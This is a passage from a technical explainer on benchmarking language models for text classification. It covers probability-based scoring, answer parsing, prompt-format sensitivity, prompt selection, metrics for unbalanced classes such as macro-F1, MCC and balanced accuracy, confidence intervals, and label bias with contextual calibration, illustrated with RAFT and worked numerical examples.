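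The alternative is to score the whole label by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the earlier ones in place. Every additional token can only lower the product, which puts long labels at a disadvantage. Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities:

(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Length normalisation can change the answer. If "company" has a probability of 0.20, and "research" has 0.10 followed by "institute" at 0.90, the products are 0.20 and 0.09, so "company" wins. Normalisation raises the second score to √0.09 = 0.30, so "research institute" wins instead. But "institute" scores well mainly because few other words follow "research" in this prompt, which doesn't show that Portland Technology Development is a research institute. Normalisation can therefore favour long labels with predictable endings.

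### Several wordings for one answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a further problem, which is that different wordings, or surface forms, of a correct answer compete for the same probability. In one example, the question is what a person who wants to be submerged in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is right but not on the list. That leaves little for the rare phrase "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher.

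Their remedy is to divide the label's probability after the full prompt by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:":

score(*y*) = P(*y* | full prompt) / P(*y* | neutral text)

The score measures how much more likely each answer is after the question than after the neutral text. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.01 after the question and 0.0001 after the neutral text, its ratio is 100. If "puddle" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001, its ratio is 20. "Whirlpool bath" is therefore chosen, even though "puddle" has the higher raw probability after the question.

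Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on GPT-3 without examples. These are some of the accuracies for the largest model, in per cent:

| Dataset | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 63.6 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 56.0 | 56.0 | 64.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
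| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The new rule was best on most of their datasets, but each of the three rules is best at least once in this table. With the same model and questions, the choice of rule changes the HellaSwag score by almost 24 points. A score is therefore hard to interpret if the scoring rule isn't reported.

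Competition between wordings matters less when the prompt lists the labels and shows them in use, because the model then puts most of its probability on them. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change which label wins if the total probability on strings outside the label set is smaller than the gap between the top two labels. For example, if two labels have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, the remaining 0.10 is too little to close the gap of 0.30.

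Minimal prompts can leave far more probability outside the label set. Pecher and colleagues found label probabilities so small that the choice between them was close to random. Rescaling hides this by turning probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0002 into 60% and 40%. A benchmark maker who scores by probability should check the labels' total before rescaling.

Lettered options avoid differences in length and wording between the answers. The prompt lists "A. company", "B. research institute" and "C. university", and the script compares the probabilities of the three letters. As with Banking77's numbers, the model has to match each letter to its label, and it may give certain letters higher probability regardless of the options.

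### Reading a written answer

Probability scoring needs the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It also suits a model that answers immediately better than one that reasons first. The usual alternative is to let the model write a reply and have a program, called a parser, extract the label from it.

Pecher and colleagues used a simple parser that searches the reply for every label name and accepts the result if exactly one occurs. This would need care on RAFT, where some label names contain others. "No complaint" contains "complaint", and "not hate speech" contains "hate speech", so the parser would find two labels in a clear negative answer and reject it. Searching for the longer name first and removing it solves the problem. Numbered labels can overlap too, so the parser in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) matches whole numbers to avoid counting "10" as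 "1".

It is safer to ask for a fixed final line, such as "Answer:" followed by the label, and to accept only its last occurrence. In *ABCD* (2026), most models used the requested form in about 98% of their replies, but the rate varies greatly among small models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed to extract an answer from 1.3% of replies on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro for Gemma-3 with 27 billion weights, 47.4% for Llama-3 with 3 billion and 69.9% for EuroLLM with 1.7 billion.

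A parser written for one prompt can also fail on another. Karmakar and Chatterjee found this fault in their own parser, which expected the chosen letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, five models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7%. When the prompt asked them to reason first, their scores fell to between 9.8% and 19.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A different parser, applied to the same replies, largely restored the scores. A score below chance is therefore a good reason to read some replies before drawing conclusions about the model.

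### Counting replies without a label

Some replies contain no usable label even after careful parsing, and researchers treat them in different ways. Suppose that out of 1,000 items with two classes, a model labels 720 correctly and 180 wrongly, and gives no usable label for 100:

| Treatment of the 100 replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| count them as wrong | 72% |
| replace them with random labels | 77% on average |
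| leave them out | 80% |

Papers differ in how they score replies from which no answer can be extracted. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts them as wrong but reports them separately from wrong labels. *ABCD* fills in a random answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out because it attributes them to faults in the models and not in the parser. A manual check of 500 replies is good evidence for this, since extraction had worked for 98.7% and most failures were contradictory, endlessly long or degenerate answers. But if the model is at fault, the reply should count as wrong, because leaving it out removes one of the model's errors from the score.

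The main score of a classification benchmark should count replies that give no valid label as wrong. Such replies are no use to someone who needs the items labelled, and excluding them would let a model raise its score by declining the hard items. In a per-class score, each one counts as a miss for the gold label's class and not as a false alarm for any other class.

The number of unparseable replies should be reported beside the score, so that a reader can recalculate it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* leaves these replies out of its main figures but also reports the result of counting them all as failures. After a timeout or other technical error, though, the script should send the prompt again. Current models often produce few unparseable replies. In *ScopeBench* (2026), 17 of 21 models produced none on any of four tasks, and asking the other four models again recovered no usable answers.

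### How far the format moves a score

Even the punctuation of a prompt can affect the result. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and varied only the colons, spaces, line breaks, capitals and numbering style, keeping the wording, the examples and their order the same. For each task they drew ten formats at random and calculated the difference between the best and worst accuracy.

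The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points across several open models and numbers of examples, and on several tasks the spread was more than 70 points. Some of the median spread would appear even if the formats were equally good, because the best and worst of ten measurements differ by chance. The extreme cases are too large to be explained by chance. On a four-class task about types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 4.3% to 82.6%. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

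This is a problem for benchmarks because the same formats aren't good for every model. A format that beat another on one model also did so on a second model only 56 to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Between the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, a lead of at least two points under one format became a deficit of at least two points under another in 14% of cases. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the best whole prompt template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets.

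Sclar and colleagues' results also depend on how they read off the answer. The figures for the open models come from comparing label probabilities. When the researchers instead checked whether a written reply began with the right label, the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Formats with low accuracy were often those where the model gave no valid label. In the stereotype task, the ranking of the two formats reversed: the one with colons scored 61.2% and the one without scored 33.2%. One possible cause is that a word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one, which affects the two methods differently.

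### Is the model sensitive, or the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the reported sensitivity to the prompt template comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, and scored the replies both by the traditional rules and with a second language model as judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates for four open models from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the models came in the same order every time.

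For the multiple-choice tests, the comparison changes both the scoring method and what is scored, since the traditional rule compared probabilities while the judge scored written replies. A good parser might have done as well as the judge. The mathematics results suggest this, because a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge. With a fixed label set, a parser has only a few strings to recognise and needs less computation than a judge.

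Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 replies per benchmark, covering 50 questions under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under every template, which supports the result from the judge that average scores barely move. For the other 27%, whether the reply was marked correct depended on the template. These differences largely cancel out in an average, but they matter to someone who needs the label of a particular item.

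None of the six benchmarks is a text-classification dataset like RAFT. Results on newer models are mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three prompt conditions on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. None of the eight models' results differed significantly between conditions, and those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points. But both models answered about 98% of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for variation.

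*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, given LegalBench's standard few-shot prompt, answered "yes" to 304 of 308 items asking whether a contract clause contains a covenant not to sue. About half of those answers were wrong. The replies were valid labels, so neither a better parser nor a judge would have changed the score. The model's accuracy recovered with a simpler prompt. Models from 2023 had done well on LegalBench's contract tasks, so a reader who saw only the standard-prompt result might conclude that a much newer model was worse at reading contracts.

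Better scoring therefore removes much, but not all, of the sensitivity to format. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible formats, which is practical for most classification tasks. The range shows whether a lead of two or three points holds when the punctuation changes.

### Choosing the prompt with extra labels

When prompts differ this much, researchers may try several and keep the best, but comparing them takes labelled items that often go unmentioned when the result is reported as a "five-shot" score. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) calls this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, every decision, including the choice of prompt, must be made using only the few labelled examples. Someone with hundreds of extra labelled items could have trained a model on them, so a fair comparison would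 set a tuned score against a method that uses the same total number of labelled items.

One study compared prompts chosen using only a few labelled examples with prompts chosen using held-out data, on nine models of up to 175 billion weights. The main test used factual questions from 41 categories, with about twelve candidate prompts and five labelled examples for each category. One selection method was cross-validation, in which the model predicts each example's answer from the other four and the researcher keeps the prompt that makes the correct answers most likely. Prompts chosen from the five examples alone scored 5 to 7 points below those chosen with held-out data, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Part of the remaining gap is luck, since the best of several prompts looks better than it is on the data used to select it.

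For most of the models, a prompt chosen by cross-validation beat a randomly chosen one only about 56% of the time. Cross-validation had a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13 points. Using up to 40 examples didn't clearly help. Three classification tasks with three or four candidate prompts each showed the same pattern. On one of them, CommitmentBank, cross-validation had a 20% chance of lowering the largest GPT-3's accuracy by 15 points.

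RAFT follows the strict rule, since Alex and colleagues made their choices on the 50 labelled items. They chose the number of examples for each task by leave-one-out validation, which they acknowledged is unreliable with so few items. Across nine of the eleven tasks, the winning settings had an average F1 of 0.72 in validation but 0.67 on the test set. The largest drop was on Terms of Service, from 0.789 to 0.574. These averages leave out Banking77, because 50 items can't cover 77 classes, and hate speech, where they used 50 examples by mistake although 25 had done better.

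Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and how they chose among them, count all labelled items that influenced any decision, and run the final system on the test set once. They also warn against reusing settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark, because the labels used for that tuning then go unnoticed. By their count, the eight-example prompts of Jiang and colleagues use thousands of labels.

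A zero-shot score can depend on labels in the same way. OpenAI's image classifier CLIP became known for its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Perez and colleagues noticed from the published code that OpenAI had tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images. OpenAI reported that tuning the prompts alone raised accuracy by 5%.

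## Unbalanced test sets and the choice of metric

Once a script has turned every reply into a label, it combines the labels into a score. Accuracy, the share of items labelled correctly, works well if the classes are about equally common. If one class is rare, a system can reach high accuracy without identifying any member of it. Other metrics correct for this in different ways, and the choice among them can change which system ranks first.

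### The metrics on one table

Suppose a model screens 100 papers for a literature review, and the gold label is "included" for ten of them. A confusion table counts the four possible outcomes:

| | Model answers "included" | Model answers "not included" |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label "included" | 8 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) |
| Gold label "not included" | 12 false positives (FP) | 78 true negatives (TN) |

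"Positive" refers to the class of interest, here "included". The next table gives the formulas, the model's scores and the scores of a program that always answers "not included":

| Metric | Formula | Model | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.40 | 0 by convention |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.53 | 0 |
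| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 scores of all classes | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the recalls of all classes | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.50 | 0 by convention |

Precision is the share of the model's "included" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the relevant papers that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower one. F1 ignores true negatives. Macro-F1 counts them by averaging F1 with a second F1 that has "not included" as the positive class, here 156/170 or 0.92. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for the two classes, here 8/10 and 78/90. The MCC measures the correlation between the model's labels and the gold labels, from −1 for complete disagreement through 0 for no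 relation to 1 for a perfect match.

The constant answer has higher accuracy than a model that finds eight of the ten relevant papers, but the model scores higher on all of the last three metrics.

Some of these names are ambiguous. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, describes a second metric that researchers also call macro-F1. It averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example, this second version gives 0.75 instead of 0.73, but the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. One team in a 2023 competition developed its system with one version and later learned that the organisers had used the other. Of 42 competition reports Opitz checked, only 23.8% gave a formula, and 73.8% gave no reason for their metric other than convention.

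Weighted F1 also causes confusion. It weights each class's F1 by the number of items in the class, so the common class dominates. *From Description to Score* (2025), a study of language models that rate software vulnerabilities, uses weighted F1 to address class imbalance, but the constant answer above would score 0.85 on it. The study also recommends reporting precision, recall and F1 for each class, which is more useful.

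### RAFT's systematic-review task

Alex and colleagues chose macro-F1 for RAFT because some of its datasets are heavily unbalanced. The systematic-review task is an extreme case, though neither their paper nor Ought's *Dataset Card for RAFT* gives its class counts, and the test labels are hidden. The share of each class can be worked out from the score of the constant-answer baseline. If a share *q* of the items has the label "not included", a program that always gives this label has a precision of *q* and a recall of 1 for that class. Its F1 is 2*q*/(1 + *q*) for "not included" and 0 for "included", so:

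macro-F1 = *q* / (1 + *q*)

The published score is 0.493, so *q* = 0.493/0.507, or about 97%. The constant answer would therefore also be about 97% accurate, and about 62 of the 2,243 test papers would be positives.

In the review itself, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (2022), Saeri, Slattery and colleagues report that they screened 2,294 titles and abstracts and read 60 of the papers (2.6%) in full. These figures closely match RAFT, which has 2,293 items including the 50 labelled examples. Only 21 of the 60 papers ended up in the review, so the reviewers probably later rejected about two thirds of the papers with the gold label "included".

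GPT-3 scored 0.027 on this task without examples. By the same formula, a program that always answered "included" would score 0.028/1.028, which is also 0.027, so GPT-3 must have accepted nearly every paper. Constant answers like this can result from label bias, a preference for certain labels whatever the text says. The gap between 0.027 and 0.493 looks like a large difference in ability, but both scores are what a program gets without reading anything. Here are the expected scores of four such programs, with 2.8% positives:

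| Rule | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| always "not included" | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| always "included" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| a coin toss for each paper | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| "included" for a random 2.8% of papers | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy gives all four the same score. Opitz proves that any rule that ignores the text has an expected balanced accuracy of 1 divided by the number of classes. The expected macro-F1 varies between such rules, so a macro-F1 of 0.45 on an unbalanced task is hard to interpret without the scores of several constant and random answers for comparison.

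Crowdworkers scored 0.468, lower than the score for giving every paper the same answer. Alex and colleagues had them label 200 papers, twice the number of examples used for the other tasks, because positives were rare. They skipped the qualification round that had selected the more accurate workers for those tasks. They took the majority choice of five workers as the human answer.

It would be wrong to conclude that these people were worse at screening than a program that rejects everything. A random 200 papers contain five or six positives on average. If there were five, very different results would lead to nearly the same macro-F1:

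| | Workers miss all five | Workers find all five |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 19 | 65 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.468 | 0.467 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The published score is compatible with both cases, so it doesn't show whether the workers' labels are useful. In the first case, they would be useless. In the second, a reviewer could read the 70 papers the workers accepted and skip the other 130 without missing anything.

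### How macro-F1 depends on the class mix

Macro-F1 can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Take a model that labels 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives correctly, and vary only the share of positives in the test set:

| Share of positives | Precision | Macro-F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
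| 3% | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The decline comes from lower precision. Among 1,000 papers with 30 positives, the model labels 24 of the positives "included" but also gives that label to 194 of the 970 negatives, so only 24 of its 218 "included" answers are right. The F1 is 0.19 for "included" and 0.89 for "not included", and the average is 0.54.

Macro-F1 gives each class the same weight in the average, but as Opitz points out, the F1 of one class still depends on how common the others are. A model's macro-F1 scores on two datasets can therefore differ because of the class mix alone. RAFT's overall score averages macro-F1 over tasks with very different mixes. This dependence on class mix undermines a common reason for choosing macro-F1. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of how well language models classify software requirements, prefers it because it "treats all classes equally".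 Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, use it on 17 classification datasets, saying that it accounts for class imbalance.

The MCC has the same problem. In the table, it falls from 0.60 to 0.25 even though the model's recall on each class is unchanged. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) describes the MCC as reliable even on unbalanced data, which is true in the sense that a constant answer can't get a high score.

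The fall in macro-F1 reflects a change that matters to users. Someone who reads every paper the model accepts will find about nine in ten irrelevant when positives make up 3% of the papers, compared with one in five at an even split. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this change. It is better for comparing a model's ability across datasets, but precision at the natural class shares is a better guide to how much work the model's mistakes will cause. Even balanced accuracy stays the same only if the texts within each class remain equally hard, which may not be true of papers from a different source.

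### The margin of error for a rare class

The precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of positives, so even a large test set can give an imprecise estimate. With 62 positives and a recall near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/62), or 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 12 points either way. Because recall counts for half of balanced accuracy, the margin for balanced accuracy is at least 6 points. Accuracy on the same 2,243 papers, if it is near 97%, has a margin of only 0.7 points. Reducing the margin for recall to 5 points would take about 384 positives, which at a share of 2.8% means labelling nearly 14,000 papers.

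The usual formula for the margin also becomes unreliable when the number of items, *n*, is small or the score, *p*, is close to 0 or 1. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations that its 95% intervals sometimes contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is one of several that do better. With *z* = 1.96, it runs between

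(*np* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

For 30 positives and a recall of 0.88, the usual formula gives an interval of 0.76 to 1.00, and Wilson's gives 0.72 to 0.96. The difference is larger for the crowdworkers who found all five positives. The usual formula gives a margin of zero around their recall of 100%, whereas Wilson's interval starts at 57%.

F1 isn't a simple proportion, so neither formula applies to it. The standard method is the bootstrap: a program draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, calculates F1, repeats this a thousand times or more and reports the range of the middle 95% of the scores. Anglin found that this basic version is also inaccurate for small samples, and proposes adding one or two invented items to each cell of the confusion table before resampling. If several texts come from the same author, the calculation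 also has to allow for their similarity, because they carry less information than the same number of independent texts. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported precision, recall or F1 for language models, fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

RAFT's 50 labelled examples contain even less information about the rare class. In the leave-one-out tests described earlier, several settings scored exactly 0.495 on the systematic-review task, which is the score for always answering "not included" when 49 of the 50 items have that label. This implies that only one paper was labelled as included. When that paper was the target, the prompt couldn't contain an example of an included paper, and for every other target the right answer was "not included", so the test can't show which prompt is best at finding relevant papers.

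### Whether to rebalance the test set

One response to these difficulties is to give every class the same number of test items, as Super-NaturalInstructions did. Accuracy then equals balanced accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 items per label, both to balance the classes and to limit the cost.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) considers a balanced test set ideal in principle but objects to both ways of getting one from unbalanced data. Discarding items from the common class wastes expensive labels, and adding items to the rare class changes the kind of text in the test. If the added items are copies, they also make the test set look larger without adding any information.

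The discarded labels matter most for precision. Suppose a model has 80% recall on both classes of the systematic-review task. At the natural shares, its precision is about 10%. If the benchmark maker keeps all 62 positives but only 62 of the 2,181 negatives, precision in the test rises to 80%, a figure that no user of the model would see. It is possible to convert it back, because precision at any share of positives *s* follows from the two recalls:

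precision = recall₊ × *s* / (recall₊ × *s* + (1 − recall₋) × (1 − *s*))

Here recall₊ is the recall on positives and recall₋ is the recall on negatives. With 62 negatives, however, recall₋ has a margin of error of 10 points, and that error alone could put precision at the natural share anywhere from 7% to 19%. With all 2,181 negatives, the range is 9% to 11%.

Balancing the test set for only some models can also distort comparisons between them. Mohammadi and colleagues used the balanced samples only for GPT-4 and ran the other models on the complete test sets. They scored every model by the MCC, which depends on the class mix. Where a complete set is unbalanced, part of the gap between GPT-4 and the other models may therefore come from the sampling.

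Test sets that keep the natural share of each class, as RAFT's do, show how a system would perform in use only if the user's own texts have the same class mix. In a literature review, the share of relevant papers depends on the search terms. A narrower search than that of Saeri and colleagues might have returned 10% relevant papers instead of 2.6%.

Counts can be rebalanced without discarding any examples, and this gives most of the same benefit. Opitz describes a correction that multiplies the counts for each gold label so that all classes have the same total. In the first example, multiplying the counts for the ten positives by nine gives 72 true positives and 18 false negatives, while the 12 false positives and 78 true negatives stay the same. Accuracy is then 150/180, or 0.83, which equals the balanced accuracy on the original counts. A benchmark maker with an existing unbalanced dataset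 should therefore keep the natural class shares and apply this correction. If the data still has to be labelled, it makes sense to look for extra positives, provided that the benchmark maker reports how they were found and what the natural share is.

### Reporting each class

A single score doesn't show how errors are distributed over the classes. Opitz reanalysed a 2017 competition in which 37 systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked the systems by average recall, and two tied for first place with 68.1%. One of them had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three classes. The fifth-placed system averaged 66.9%, but its recalls were all between 64.0% and 69.8%, and it had the highest accuracy of the top eight systems. Someone who didn't know which kind of tweet would be most common might reasonably prefer it. Opitz suggests reporting the recall of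 every class when there are few classes, and allowing several winners when there is no strong reason to prefer one metric.

For a two-class task, the simplest solution is to publish the four counts of the confusion table. Readers could calculate every metric in this section from them and would not have to infer RAFT's class shares from the score of a constant answer. With more classes, the table is larger but can go in an appendix. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which tests language models on sorting survey answers, uses macro-F1 as its main score, gives results for each category and puts accuracy, weighted F1 and other metrics in an appendix.

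Per-class figures for very rare classes are noisy, and so are averages that include them. In a ten-class task where one class has only two test items, changing the answer to one of them moves balanced accuracy by 5 points. A wrong gold label on one of them can have the same effect.

### Which errors cost more

The choice of metric also determines how much each kind of error counts. Accuracy weights a missed positive and a false positive equally. In balanced accuracy, a missed positive counts as much as *N*/*P* false positives, where *N* and *P* are the numbers of negatives and positives. RAFT's systematic-review task has 2,181 negatives and 62 positives, so missing one relevant paper counts as much as accepting about 35 irrelevant ones. This weighting may be about right for a thorough review, but it results from the class mix rather than a deliberate choice.

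Alex and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need to avoid false positives and others false negatives, and that an ideal measure of practical value would reflect this. In medicine, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assess 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They use two criteria: whether predicting the true probabilities would get the best expected score, and whether the measure either ignores how much errors matter or accounts for it properly. F1 is the only measure that fails both. They also reject weighting the two recalls equally, because the two kinds of error almost never matter equally in medicine. They propose agreeing first on how much each kind of error matters. For example, for a model that helps decide on surgery for ovarian tumours, a commonly recommended threshold allows up to nine unnecessary advanced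 operations for each malignant tumour treated. Several of the measures they recommend need probabilities, which a benchmark that records only labels can't supply, but weights for the two kinds of error can be applied directly to a confusion table.

An example from Collot and colleagues shows how much depends on the costs. They compare two judges, meaning classifiers that decide whether a model's reply breaks a rule, on 1,000 replies of which 83 do:

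| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 63 | 47 |
| False positives | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

They consider A the better judge because they want to compare how often different models break the rule. If two models' true rates differ by some amount, the rates a judge measures differ by that amount times (recall₊ + recall₋ − 1). This factor, known as Youden's J, is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, and it always ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy.

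The argument leaves out sampling error. A flags 19.6% of the replies and B 11.6%, and the higher rate varies more from sample to sample. The standard deviation of a single verdict is 0.40 for A and 0.32 for B. Dividing each J by this gives about 1.5 for both, so the two judges would detect a difference between two models about equally well. Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons that included sampling error. Balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges in 75.2% of them, macro-F1 in 70.7% and accuracy in 67.5%. This supports balanced accuracy for their purpose, though its margin over macro-F1 is modest.

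For a team that has to act on each flagged reply, the counts are more useful than any of these scores. Judge A finds 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each additional violation. The team should choose A if it is willing to check four harmless replies to catch one more violation, and B if it is not.

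## Unbalanced examples in the prompt and bias towards certain labels

The class balance of a dataset affects the examples in the prompt as well as the score. In RAFT's systematic-review task, about 2.8% of the papers are labelled "included", so a random draw of 50 examples has a 24% chance of containing no included papers and a 35% chance of containing exactly one. With only 20 random examples, the chance of having none rises to 57%. A 95% chance of getting at least one included paper would require labelling 106 randomly drawn papers.

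Random draws are often unbalanced even when the classes are equally common. With two such classes and four examples, only 37.5% of draws contain two examples of each class. Another 50% split three to one, and in the remaining 12.5% all four examples have the same label.

The effect of unbalanced examples depends on how strongly a model's predictions follow the proportions of labels in the prompt. GPT-3's predictions followed them strongly. Later models show this tendency less on average, but with some large exceptions.

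### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, prompted a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters using ten sets of four labelled film-review sentences, trying each set in every order. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. In a prompt with two reviews, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came second.

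"Calibrate Before Use" traces the instability of few-shot accuracy to three biases. One is majority-label bias, a tendency to predict the label that occurs most often among the examples in the prompt. This bias can make one example worse than none. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries on 14 topics, a small GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to an average of 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's label.

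Recency bias is a model's tendency to repeat labels from the end of the prompt. When three positive examples were followed by one negative example, nearly 90% of the small model's predictions were negative. A balanced prompt that ended with two negative examples also produced mostly negative predictions.

Common-token bias comes from the training text, not the prompt. The topics in DBPedia are equally common, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, the frequency of a label name on the web correlated with how often GPT-3 predicted it in a zero-shot prompt (0.67). Balancing the examples can't remove this bias, since it appears even when the prompt contains no examples.

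The three biases mostly shift the probabilities in one direction without changing how the texts rank by probability. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave so many texts a high probability of "Positive" that the usual cut-off of 50% produced frequent false positives. A cut-off of 68% would have made 94% of the answers correct, but finding it required labelled validation items.

### Contextual calibration

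Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without labelled items. Suppose that the probability of label *y* for text *x* is proportional to *b*(*y*) × *s*(*y*, *x*). Here *b*(*y*) is the bias, which is the same for every text, and *s*(*y*, *x*) is the support that the text gives to the label. A text without content, such as "N/A", supports all labels equally, so its probabilities P₀(*y*) are proportional to *b*(*y*) alone. Dividing by them removes the bias:

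corrected score(*y*) = P(*y* | *x*) / P₀(*y*)

In their example, a prompt with one negative and one positive review gives "N/A" a 61.8% probability of "Positive". Take a review that the same prompt scores at 58% Positive:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Corrected score | 0.94 | 1.10 |

The answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative". With two classes, the division is equivalent to moving the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%.

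Holtzman and colleagues' correction for competing wordings also divides by a neutral probability. However, Zhao and colleagues keep the examples in the neutral prompt, so their neutral probability, P₀, also includes the majority-label and recency biases of that prompt.

With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised the average accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on each of the six classification datasets. The gain was 0.7 points on film-review sentiment, where accuracy was already 93.6%, and 24.9 points on AGNews, a set of news articles on four topics. On AGNews, the standard deviation of accuracy across five random sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3.

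Part of the AGNews result may reflect tuning. Zhao and colleagues averaged P₀ over three neutral inputs ("N/A", a mask marker and an empty string) because this combination had worked best on AGNews, and then used it everywhere. When they compared neutral inputs using prompts without examples, calibrated accuracy on AGNews ranged from 57.3% to 66.5% depending on the neutral input, against 48.5% without calibration. By the standard of Perez and colleagues, the labels used to choose the combination count as extra labelled data.

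### Measuring the bias directly

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured label bias directly on 279 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, because an increase in accuracy doesn't show how much bias was present or how much remains. They tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion weights: the base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama-2 models, one Mistral model and two Falcon models.

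Their first measure, BiasScore, uses the label probabilities. For each label, a program averages the probability over the texts of each gold class and then averages those results over the classes, so that common classes don't count for more. With *k* labels and an average probability of p̄(*y*) for label *y*:

BiasScore = ½ × Σ |p̄(*y*) − 1/*k*|

The second, the relative standard deviation of class accuracy (RSD), uses only the answers. If acc*ᵢ* is the accuracy on class *i* and acc is the overall accuracy:

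RSD = √((1/*k*) × Σ (acc*ᵢ* − acc)²) / acc

Both are 0 if there is no bias. Here is a toy case with four tweets:

| Gold label | Probability of "complaint" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| complaint | 0.9 | complaint |
| complaint | 0.7 | complaint |
| no complaint | 0.6 | complaint |
| no complaint | 0.2 | no complaint |

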